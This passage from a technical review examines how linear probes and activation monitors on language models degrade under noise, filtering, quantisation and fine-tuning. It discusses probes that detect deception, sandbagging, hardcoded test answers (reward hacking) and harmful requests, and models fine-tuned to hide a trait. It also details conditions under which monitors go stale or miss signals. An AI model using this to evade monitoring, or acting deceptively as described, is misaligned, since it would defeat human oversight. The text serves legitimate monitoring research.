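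The rotation is also surprisingly harmful for its size. At σ = 0.15 it moves each vector by 0.24, as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.008 does, and noise at that level reduced AUC by less than 5%. Even at σ = 0.25, the highest value in the paper's sensitivity tests, the rotation moves each vector only as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.013.

A large common shift in the scores would explain part of the pattern. If it pushed nearly all comments to the same side of the threshold, accuracy on the balanced test set would be close to 50% and many of the errors would be confident. Rescaling the vectors to length one can cause such a shift because, at σ = 0.028, it shrinks the original part of each vector, including the common mean, by 23%. AUC would still be high unless the program computed it from the yes-or-no answers instead of the scores, which would make it 0.5 whenever all comments got the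 same answer. This is only a guess, and the paper defines AUC using the predicted probabilities.

The discrepancy between the arithmetic and the reported collapse therefore remains unexplained. Repeating the shared-shift test and recording the mean and spread of each class's scores would show whether the probe stopped ranking examples correctly or only its threshold became wrong.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that their simulation may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown. Their experiment does not show that a 1° change in the representations is enough to break a probe, or that updates usually break probes. Their advice to check a probe on labelled data after an update is still sensible.

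### What to report

A better description of a perturbation's size would help, but neither length nor angle predicts how much a probe's performance drops. In the rescaled OLMo experiment, accuracy fell to the chosen level only when the noise was about 14 times as long as the representation, which corresponds to an angle of 86°. Sahoo and colleagues report chance performance at 31°. In the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, representations of the same prompts had moved by 16° to 38°, but the AUC of fixed probes on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size moved representations by less than 1° and flipped 0.14% of predictions.

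Three figures together make such results comparable:

- **Total length.** Divide the length of the movement by the length of the representation. For independent noise this is σ√d/‖h‖, so a paper that gives σ should also state d and the typical length of h.
- **Angle.** Give the angle between the representation before and after the movement, or its cosine. For short perpendicular movements this adds little to the length, but it separates rotation from mere scaling, which has an angle of zero.
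- **Spread along the probe direction.** Project the movements onto the probe direction, take their standard deviation, and divide it by the spread within a class. For independent noise this is the ratio σ/τ in the AUC formula. Any average movement along the probe direction needs a separate figure, because it shifts the threshold without changing the ranking.

The spread must be measured in the coordinates that the probe uses, after any standardisation. In the example with a cosine of 0.99 and uncorrelated coordinates, noise of σ = 0.02 has a relative length of 0.6, an angle of 31° and a spread of six within-class standard deviations along the probe direction. A reader could have predicted a large loss of AUC only from the last figure.

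## What happens when the representation is filtered?

A filter is an operation that removes or weakens part of a representation, for example by projecting it onto a few directions or averaging it over tokens. Unlike noise, a filter moves each representation by an amount that an engineer can compute exactly. If the filter is a matrix P that turns h into Ph, a fixed probe's score changes by

−w·(h − Ph)

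The prediction stays the same as long as filtering changes the score by less than the score's absolute value. This condition is less strict than the margin bound because only movement along the probe direction matters, not the total amount of h that the filter removes.

A probe with weights (1, 0) and b = −0.5 gives the representation (1, 3) a score of 0.5. A filter that keeps only the first coordinate reduces the squared length by 90%, from 10 to 1, but doesn't change the score. The representation (1, 10) also has a score of 0.5. Removing only its first coordinate reduces the squared length by about 1%, but the score drops to −0.5 and the prediction flips.

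If P is an orthogonal projection, the part it removes from h can only affect the score through the part it would remove from w:

|w·(h − Ph)| ≤ ‖w − Pw‖ ‖h − Ph‖

Suppose the filter P removes 1% of the squared length of both the representation and the probe's weight vector w. The removed part of each is then a tenth as long as the original vector, so filtering moves the representation along the probe direction by at most 1% of the representation's length. An engineer can compute ‖w − Pw‖, the length of the part removed from w, from the probe and the filter alone. If it is zero, filtering doesn't change any input's score.

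### Filtering before or after fitting

A filter can act on the inputs of an existing probe or on the data used to train a new one. In the first case, applying a filter matrix P to the representation h gives w·Ph = (Pᵀw)·h, where w is the probe's weight vector. The fixed probe therefore behaves like a different probe on the unfiltered representation, with weights Pᵀw that were not trained to separate the classes.

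A probe fitted on filtered data has weights suited to that data, but its score is still a linear function of h. Filtering a single vector therefore never makes a new linear classifier possible. With unlimited training data of the same kind as the test data, it could not improve the best achievable probe. Filtering can help when examples are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, because it stops the fit from using misleading directions.

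Invertible filters, such as one that halves a coordinate, harm only probes that are not refitted, because refitting can compensate for any invertible affine map. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that a probe restricted to a few coordinates is an exception, because a rotation can spread the information in one coordinate over many.

### Keeping the leading principal components

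A common filter keeps the principal components with the most variance and discards the rest. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example from earlier sections, the first coordinate holds 94% of the variance within each class. Keeping only that coordinate lowers the AUC of the logistic probe from 0.94 to 0.76 and the AUC of the difference-of-means probe from 0.81 to 0.76. Real probes can rely on components with much less variance than the discarded coordinate. The unpenalised birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues pointed in a direction with less than a millionth of the variance of the leading component.

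Labels can help find better components. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on representations from 11 language models to predict whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was correct. They filtered the representations with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the label. In every model, AUC peaked at two to eight dimensions and fell as more were added. For GPT-2, it was 0.76 with three dimensions and 0.62 with 32.

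Cho and colleagues attribute the fall to extra directions that carry no information about correctness. But their penalised probe on GPT-2's full representation reached 0.80, so having many dimensions does not alone ruin a probe. The probe whose score fell may have used the later components to fit chance patterns in the training labels.

### Components that transfer between datasets

A filter can also improve a probe's performance on a new dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 roleplaying responses, 172 of them deceptive. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two of them, the model acts as a trader who may conceal insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm it. In the third, Sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform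 on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying data. Probes trained directly on the new datasets using only these components reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contained the necessary information. A greedy search then added one component at a time, always the one that most improved AUC on the new dataset. They used the new dataset's labels to choose components but fitted the weights only on roleplaying data, and they measured AUC on examples the search had not seen. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components.

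| Input to the probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the remaining dataset, Insider Trading Confirm, the unfiltered probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement. On the two harder datasets, keeping the highest-variance components did far worse than keeping the same number of components chosen by greedy search. Ten of the roleplaying probe's 15 highest-weight components were among the top 12 by variance. The greedy searches for all three datasets together picked only two of those 12.

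The greedy search needs labels from the new dataset, so its results show what filtering can achieve rather than what an engineer could expect on unseen data. The language model, GPT-5-mini, worked without those labels. For each component, it read the roleplaying examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a high rating to one component that separated denying or deflecting from giving details. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating the model gave. Using only these components closed 78% of the gap between the full representation and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging.

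The experiment did not include a comparison between these 19 components and 19 drawn at random, so some of the gain could come from dropping leading components that were specific to roleplaying, and not from the language model's judgement. It also covers only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

### Removing a concept

Other filters aim to remove a particular concept, such as a writer's gender. The simplest subtracts the component of h along a unit vector v, which changes a fixed probe's score by −(w·v)(v·h). If the cosine between v and the probe direction is 0.1 and h has a component of 20 along v, the subtraction moves h by −2 along the probe direction. If v is the probe direction, every input gets the score b.

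Removing a probe's direction does not necessarily remove the concept. In the two-coordinate example, a probe refitted after projecting out the logistic direction still has an AUC of 0.75, because the class means differ in the remaining dimension. Projecting out the difference of means instead makes the class means equal, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

This may explain why two methods of removing directions gave different results in Cho and colleagues' study. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier and projects out its direction, lowered AUC for correctness step by step, with the largest drop after the first direction. RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal most harms linear classifiers, lowered AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models by removing only one direction.

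*LEACE* (2023) derives a closed formula for erasing a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it as the smallest change, by mean squared distance, that makes the concept useless to a linear predictor. For a concept with two groups, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δ · [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ]

where Δ is the difference between the group means, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the representations. The fraction measures how far h lies towards one group, and the filter moves h back along Δ by that amount. A fixed probe for another property is therefore unaffected on every input if its weights are perpendicular to Δ.

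"Useless" here means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant one under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, a linear predictor's scores can still rank examples informatively. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups have an average score of 0, but the AUC is 0.75.

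Erasing one concept can leave probes for others usable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies with a nonlinear filter, then trained three new kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes recovered gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the majority gender, and still identified the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tried a cruder method, removing the leading principal component, to rid document embeddings of traces of a text's source or language. The benefits were less consistent than with LEACE, and performance on a general benchmark fell sharply.

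### Reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation h as a sum of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Feature i contributes its activation fᵢ times a fixed direction dᵢ. Replacing h with this reconstruction, ĥ, changes the score of a fixed probe with weights w by −w·(h − ĥ), even though the encoder isn't linear.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the effect of filtering on a published probe for Qwen3-8B. The probe detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. Its average raw score, which they call a margin, was 3.84 on the original representations and 1.00 on the reconstructions. The other 74% of the original score came from the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 features that best accounted for the score flipped 32.7% of predictions on the reconstructions,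 but only 2.1% on the original representations.

General measures of reconstruction quality can miss a loss of probe signal. For a different probe, on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the reported cosine similarity between original and reconstructed representations is 0.89, and the normalised squared error is 0.21. An error of that size could contain almost none of a probe's signal or nearly all of it, so an engineer should also compare the probe's scores before and after reconstruction.

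The same formula predicts that when a filter deletes feature i, the score changes by −fᵢ(w·dᵢ), which depends on both the feature's activation and its alignment with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 features at a time from the Gemma representations. The score changed by 16% when they chose features by alignment alone, by 40% when they also took activation into account, and by 0.2% when they chose features at random.

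Fitting a new probe on the features avoids the mismatch but not the loss of information. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an autoencoder that keeps 64 active features per token and sets the rest to zero. Because zeroing features discards some information, the paper also tried probes on the feature values before that step.

### Averaging over tokens

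Many probes take the average of T token vectors as input. If the noise in each token is independent, averaging divides it by √T. A signal present in every token keeps its full size, but a signal in only one token shrinks by a factor of T. With 100 tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio improves tenfold for the constant signal and worsens tenfold for the one-token signal.

More generally, if k of T tokens carry the signal, averaging all T multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by k/√T, compared with reading one of those k tokens alone. Averaging 100 tokens therefore helps only if more than ten carry the signal, and averaging 900,000 helps only if more than about 950 do. In practice, averaging helps less than this, because tokens in the same text share context and their noise is correlated. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of 0.1, averaging cannot reduce the noise variance below a tenth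 of its original value.

Kramár and colleagues observed this dilution when they used probes to detect cyberattack requests in very long prompts, where a short request sits beside whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. With a probe trained in the same way, taking the maximum of a moving average of the token scores instead reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 1.73%.

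However, false alarms on long benign prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. The maximum score grows with the number of tokens even if nothing harmful is present. The largest of 100 independent Gaussian scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 900,000 is about 4.9. A threshold chosen on short prompts, as in this experiment, can therefore be too low for long ones. False alarms also rose from 8% to 75% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

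The best way to pool token representations before fitting a probe depends on the task. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared averaging over tokens with using only the last token in Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging raised accuracy from 34.5% to 85.4% on a set of banking queries, but reduced it from 91.0% to 53.9% on next-token prediction. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text. The last token worked best for the environmental theme, while the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens worked best for the other two.

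### Frequency filters

Averaging is the extreme case of a frequency filter. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, introduced such filters for language models. They treated each coordinate's values across a text as a signal and used the discrete cosine transform to express it as a sum of waves. For N tokens, the weight of wave k is

f_k = Σ xₙ cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

where xₙ is the coordinate's value at token n, counting from 0. The wave with k = 0 is constant, and its weight is N times the average. A filter sets the weights outside a chosen band to zero and transforms the result back into one vector per token.

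Tamkin and colleagues filtered BERT's representations into five frequency bands and fitted new probes for each band. The probes predicted a word's part of speech, the type of utterance in a dialogue (such as an apology), or the topic of a document.

| Band | Waves (k) | Tokens per cycle, N = 512 | Best band for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or more | Topic |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | – |
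| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Utterance type |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | – |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |

(The cycle lengths follow from the formula, in which wave k repeats every 2N/k tokens. The paper gives lengths about four times shorter.)

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, repeated two of these tests and added a filter that gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1, learned together with the probe. Accuracy at predicting topic was 41.3% without a filter, 71.2% with the low band and 72.1% with the learned filter. For part of speech, the best fixed band was about 5 points worse than no filter, while the learned filter reached 95.9%, only 0.1 points better than no filter. On seven tasks in six languages, learned filters mainly helped with properties of a whole text. For example, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another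 rose from 44.1% to 56.3%.

Part of the large gain for topic comes from added context and not from removing harmful variation. The probe classifies each token separately, and a low-frequency filter mixes information from the whole text into every token's vector. Without the filter, the probe has only one token's vector to work with. The gain is consistent with the rule that filtering creates no new linear classifiers, because that rule applies to filtering a single vector.

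All these experiments refitted the probe. The effect on a fixed probe is easy to predict, because filtering every coordinate in the same way and then computing w·h gives the same result as computing w·h for each token and then filtering those values. A filter that removes the constant wave subtracts the text's average w·h from each token's value, so a fixed probe can no longer detect a property that raises w·h equally for every token in a text.

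Frequency filters can also shape the model during training. Tamkin and colleagues assigned each of the five bands to a fifth of BERT's final-layer coordinates and trained the model further. Topic accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 32.2% for a model that had the same extra training without filters, while part-of-speech accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.9%. Later work builds differences in timescale into sparse autoencoders. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the group of features that changes more smoothly from token to token carries more information about meaning and context. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each feature has its own learned timescale, and the slowest features respond to broad subject areas while the fast ones respond to local strings and syntax.

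### Can the right subspace be estimated?

Most of these filters depend on directions estimated from a limited sample, and another sample might give different ones. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test for whether the subspace spanned by such directions is stable. Let Γ be the average of hhᵀ over all inputs, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let the subspace be the span of its top k eigenvectors. The eigengap is g = λ_k − λ_(k+1). Suppose an estimate of Γ from n examples differs from Γ by at most e in operator norm. By Huang's condition, a probe in the estimated subspace is stable if e < g.

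The proof has four steps:

1. **Angle.** The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the largest angle θ between the true and estimated subspaces. Huang states it as sin θ ≤ e/g.
2. **Scores.** Give two probes the same coefficients, one in each subspace, after aligning the two sets of axes. If the coefficients have length one and no representation is longer than B, the scores differ by at most (1 + √2)B sin θ.
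3. **Predictions.** Assume that at most a share Ct^κ of inputs have a true score within t of zero. A prediction can only change if its score is smaller than the difference from step 2, so the share that changes is at most C[(1 + √2)B e/g]^κ.
4. **Sample size.** A concentration inequality for random matrices shows that e shrinks roughly as √(log d / n). The number of examples needed therefore grows as (log d)/g², and halving the eigengap quadruples it.

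The bound in step 1 is too strong by a factor of two. Suppose Γ has eigenvalues 1 and 0 along two axes, and the estimate has 0.49 and 0.51 along the same axes. Then e is 0.51 and g is 1, so the condition holds, but the top eigenvector has switched axes and θ is 90°. The bound sin θ ≤ 2e/g holds in general, so the error must be less than half the eigengap to guarantee anything.

Huang tested the theory on synthetic data with Gaussian and heavier-tailed Student-t distributions, using 100 to 1,000 examples. Every measured angle was below e/g, which is possible because random errors rarely point in the worst direction. The rate of changed predictions shifted abruptly at around 500 examples, where e was close to g. Clipping extreme values made little difference to the Gaussian data but stabilised the Student-t data, with the best cutoff at the 51st to 53rd percentile. However, the search in Huang's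 guide for real networks only covers cutoffs from the 80th to the 98th percentile. Huang does not test the condition on a real network.

A more basic weakness is that Γ does not use the labels. Huang argues that it captures task-relevant directions because, unlike a covariance matrix, it keeps the mean. But replacing the labels with those of an unrelated property would leave Γ, the eigengap and the verdict unchanged. A large mean shared by both classes would also produce a wide eigengap without helping to separate them.

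In the two-coordinate example, with the class means on either side of zero, the eigenvalues are about 5.1 and 0.4. This gap makes the top direction easy to estimate, but a probe restricted to it has an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the best linear probe. The same problem appears in Yoo and Skapars' results on a real model, where the components with the most variance transferred poorly to the two harder datasets.

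The components that did transfer might be difficult to estimate, because they came from only 231 examples and many were far down the variance ranking, where neighbouring eigenvalues are usually close together. A second roleplaying sample could produce quite different components, but Yoo and Skapars did not test this. An engineer could check by computing the components on separate halves of the data, fitting a probe within each set of components, and comparing the two probes' directions and their AUCs on held-out labelled examples.

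## Does a fixed probe keep working after the model is updated?

An engineer can calculate how a filter changes a probe's score, but has to measure the effect of a model update by running the same prompts through the old and new models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) made this comparison for twelve routine updates. Fixed probes nearly always kept their AUC after updates that only quantized the model, but often lost much of it after fine-tuning. These results are more mixed than those of Sahoo and colleagues, who simulated drift and concluded that every update calls for retraining.

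### Twelve updates to two models

Duan used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained probes for four properties of a prompt:

- **Harmfulness:** whether the prompt is a harmful request.
- **Privacy:** whether the text contains personal information.
- **Refusal:** whether an XSTest prompt is really unsafe or only sounds alarming.
- **High stakes:** whether a situation is high-stakes or low-stakes, using synthetic prompts built from templates.

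The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's representation at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training prompts.

Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The other seven used LoRA, whose added weights form a low-rank matrix BA for each weight matrix W:

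W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the update. Duan used r = 16 and trained separate LoRA updates for general instruction-following, safety, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Each counts as two updates, one with BA kept separate while the model runs and one with BA merged into W. The last update, QLoRA, is a safety update trained on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

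A "cell" is one combination of model, property, update, layer and probe. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which leaves 2,520. In all 2,520, the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

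| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

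Of the 840 quantisation cells, 1.9% had a large drop. With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, large drops stay below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for each kind of LoRA. Duan suggests that quantisation disturbs probes less because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them.

The 720 LoRA cells come from only six LoRA updates, three per model, so the evidence is less broad than the number of cells makes it look. The merged versions repeat the same measurements almost exactly, and only three cells had a large drop in one version but not the other. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats all 720 cells as independent, so it is too narrow for predicting the results of another fine-tuning run. However, training the safety update with three random seeds gave similar results, with median changes in AUC that differed by at most 0.024.

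Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but its updates used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained both kinds of update on the same refusal data and tested fixed XSTest probes. These are the falls in AUC, in percentage points, after training on 256 and 512 examples:

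| Model | QLoRA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 and 9.8 | 9.7 and 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 and 5.8 | 8.1 and 5.1 |

QLoRA was not consistently worse, so the especially large drops in Duan's results may come from the safety data. Bakker and Louizos confirmed that quantisation alone does less harm, lowering AUC by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the larger model and 2.3 to 3.6 on the smaller one, mostly because of a single layer.

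### Privacy probes and refusal probes

Results varied almost as much between the four properties as between the updates. The changes below are medians over all updates, including quantisation. Recall is the share of positive examples the probe detects at a threshold that allows the stated false-alarm rate.

| Property | AUC before | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false alarms (points) | Change in recall at 5% (points) | Large drops | Failures |
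|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | −13.8 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | −8.7 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | −6.9 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 8% | 0% |

Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher than those in the table. At least 80% of privacy cells had a large drop after fine-tuning, compared with at most 12% of refusal cells.

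Part of this difference arises because AUC is less sensitive near the top of its scale. Under the Gaussian formula, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 36% of its class separation before AUC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Converting the medians the same way gives typical separation losses of about 31% for privacy, 12% for both harmfulness and high stakes, and 8% for refusal. Privacy is still the most fragile, but the gap between harmfulness and high stakes disappears.

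A small drop in AUC can come with a large drop in recall for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. The high-stakes probe's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 points. These recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows at most one false alarm.

Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily, but does not test this. Training on privacy data can be only part of the explanation, because in a smaller set of cells covering three updates, including safety training, the privacy probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each update.

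The refusal probe may not be as stable under other fine-tuning runs either. Bakker and Louizos used the same XSTest prompts, and one of their models was also Qwen2.5-7B, but their probes lost 5 to 10 points on average after refusal training. Duan's refusal probes lost a median of half a point, a figure that includes quantisation. So an operator can't assume that a probe for a given property will survive fine-tuning just because a similar one did.

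### How likely is a well-chosen probe to fail?

Duan's rates are averages over six fixed layers, whereas an operator would normally pick the layer where the probe works best. For their 18 comparisons on published model updates, Shire and Kim chose the layer and the penalty on large weights by validation AUC. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, compared with fewer than 600 in Duan's benchmark, and averaged the AUCs over five random seeds. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 averages showed a large drop or a failure. The same was true after nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, although in one run the probe from a single seed lost 0.055 AUC.

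The choice of layer and penalty seems to explain some of the difference. At other layers, AUC fell by up to 0.106 after the published updates, and by up to 0.157 when Shire and Kim used a weaker penalty. They also averaged over tokens instead of using only the last one, and tested different models and data, so the comparison does not show how much each choice matters. Still, 43% probably overestimates the risk for a carefully chosen harmfulness probe. Tsatsos also found that probes trained on base models kept a similar AUC on distilled and chat versions.

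The old threshold can still fail after an update, either by missing more harmful prompts or by raising more false alarms. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the AUC of Shire and Kim's probe only fell from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, false alarms at least doubled. Duan's recall figures don't measure this problem because they use a threshold chosen to give the stated false-alarm rate on the updated model.

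Duan's benchmark also covers only two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and its main results come from short prompts rather than long conversations or the models' own answers. In a check on 12 cells, probes lost 0.082 AUC on responses and 0.030 on prompts. One of the four properties is synthetic, but excluding it raises the rate of large drops to 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA.

### Has the information moved or disappeared?

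A probe can become stale because the property is now encoded along a different direction, or because the representation no longer contains it in a linear form. Training a new probe on the updated model helps to distinguish these cases. Duan measured how much of the lost AUC this recovers:

recovery = (AUC refitted − AUC fixed) / (AUC before − AUC fixed)

If a probe falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and a refitted one reaches 0.85, recovery is 1. The median recovery over 42 cells was 0.981, so in these cells most of the information had moved within the representation rather than been lost. Duan also repaired stale probes without new labels, as described in a later section.

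Recovery was less complete with reinforcement learning in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model while its developers trained it with rewards for correct code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. The probe had to identify that task from the last token's representation.

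| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 86.4% | 71.4% | 15.0 points |
| Refitted | 86.4% | 79.2% | 7.2 points |

Refitting the probe recovered only about half of the lost performance. If the update had applied an invertible affine map to the representations, a probe refitted with enough data would have recovered all of it. The update therefore removed some information or made it harder to read with a linear probe.

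Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the two losses do not measure rotation and lost information separately. With limited training data, a refitted probe can do worse just because the signal now lies in directions that are harder to estimate. In another test on the same series of checkpoints, refitted probes showed no clear trend, although the model's own answers became less accurate. The result also comes from a single training run, and the team has not released all of the underlying data.

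The 52% recovery here and Duan's 98% are not directly comparable because one measures accuracy at choosing among many possible tasks and the other measures AUC for two classes. But the OLMo result shows that reinforcement learning can make a probe stale, even though the reinforcement-learning checkpoints Tsatsos compared had hardly changed.

### When the update changes what the model believes

A fixed probe's AUC can also fall because the model's beliefs have changed. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe an AI with an unusual trait, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. The documents mention invented companies and AI systems as if they were real.

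The team fitted truth probes to the original models, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to fine-tuned models, which they made either by training the chat model directly or by training the base model and adding the resulting weight update to the chat model. The table gives the AUC averaged over four traits. The general statements were in chat format with no system prompt.

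| Test | Model | Before | Chat model trained directly | Update from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General true and false statements | Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.949 |
| General true and false statements | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| Real and non-real entities | Qwen3-14B | 0.844 | 0.649 | 0.753 |
| Real and non-real entities | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.843 | 0.819 | 0.829 |

The large fall for Qwen on entities may reflect a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe. When the team asked the directly trained model whether things were real, its answers for real and made-up entities differed by an average of 31 percentage points, down from 87. A probe that accurately read the model's beliefs would also separate these entities less well. The general statements are a better test of staleness, since the documents gave the model no reason to change its answers about Spanish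 translations. The probes' scores fell less on these statements, but the drop from 0.978 to 0.899 for Qwen would still count as large by Duan's criterion.

The amount of drift depended on how the team presented the same documents. With a special tag in front of each document, the directly trained Qwen models kept an AUC of 0.970 on general statements, compared with 0.899 without it. Random seeds mattered little, with three seeds for one trait giving AUCs between 0.827 and 0.842. Across the four traits, AUCs ranged from 0.835 to 0.930.

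Later training can also reverse a drop in a probe's performance. After the team fine-tuned the directly trained Qwen models on conversations that taught them to hide their trait, the AUC on entities rose from 0.649 to 0.907, higher than in the original model. An engineer who tests a probe only after the first of several updates could therefore discard one whose performance would have recovered.

The same probes also had an AUC of 1.000 on plain general statements in two fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. This suggests that probes do not always go stale when a large model is fine-tuned. The test is weak, though, because the statements were of the same kinds as the probes' training data, and AUC can stay at 1 even when the classes become considerably less separated.

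### Can an operator predict which probes will become stale?

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan trained regression models to predict the change in AUC from facts available beforehand. These included the model, property, layer and type of update, the probe's original AUC and recall, and geometric measures such as the length of its weight vector, the distance between the class means and the margins of its training examples.

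Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the cells in exactly the right order. For comparison, simple baselines predicted the average change for similar cells, such as all those with the same property and layer. Each test left one group of cells out of the training data:

| Left out | Best baseline | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
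| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last result may overstate how well the trained predictor handles a new kind of update, which an operator will often face. Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, so when one was left out, the training data still included the other, whose results were almost identical. The same overlap affects the test that leaves out one update. The trained predictor also had more chances to do well by luck, since Duan reports the best of 16 combinations of method and features against the best of eight baselines.

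Even so, the ranking could save work. When an operator could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them by predicted risk identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to check first, not as a substitute for checking.

Most of the predictive power came from the model, property, layer and update, which alone gave a rank correlation of 0.67. Adding the probe's original performance and related measures raised it to 0.68, and adding the geometric features raised it to 0.70. The geometric features describe how well separated the classes were before the update. They contain no information about how far the update will move the representations or whether it will move them along the probe direction.

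## Does drift run along the direction the probe reads?

Drift changes a fixed probe's scores only to the extent that it moves representations along the probe direction. Duan measured how often probes became stale but did not examine the directions in which the updates moved representations.

If an update moves an input's representation by δ, its score changes by w·δ. If G is the gap between the two classes' mean scores before the update, the class separation afterwards is

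d′ = (G + average of w·δ over positives − average of w·δ over negatives) / new spread within a class

A shift that is the same for both classes cancels in this formula and only leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Movement that brings the classes closer together reduces d′. If the class means are at +1 and −1, an update that lowers the positive class's scores by 0.5 and raises the negative class's by 0.5 halves d′ without changing the average score.

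### Probes on eight successor models

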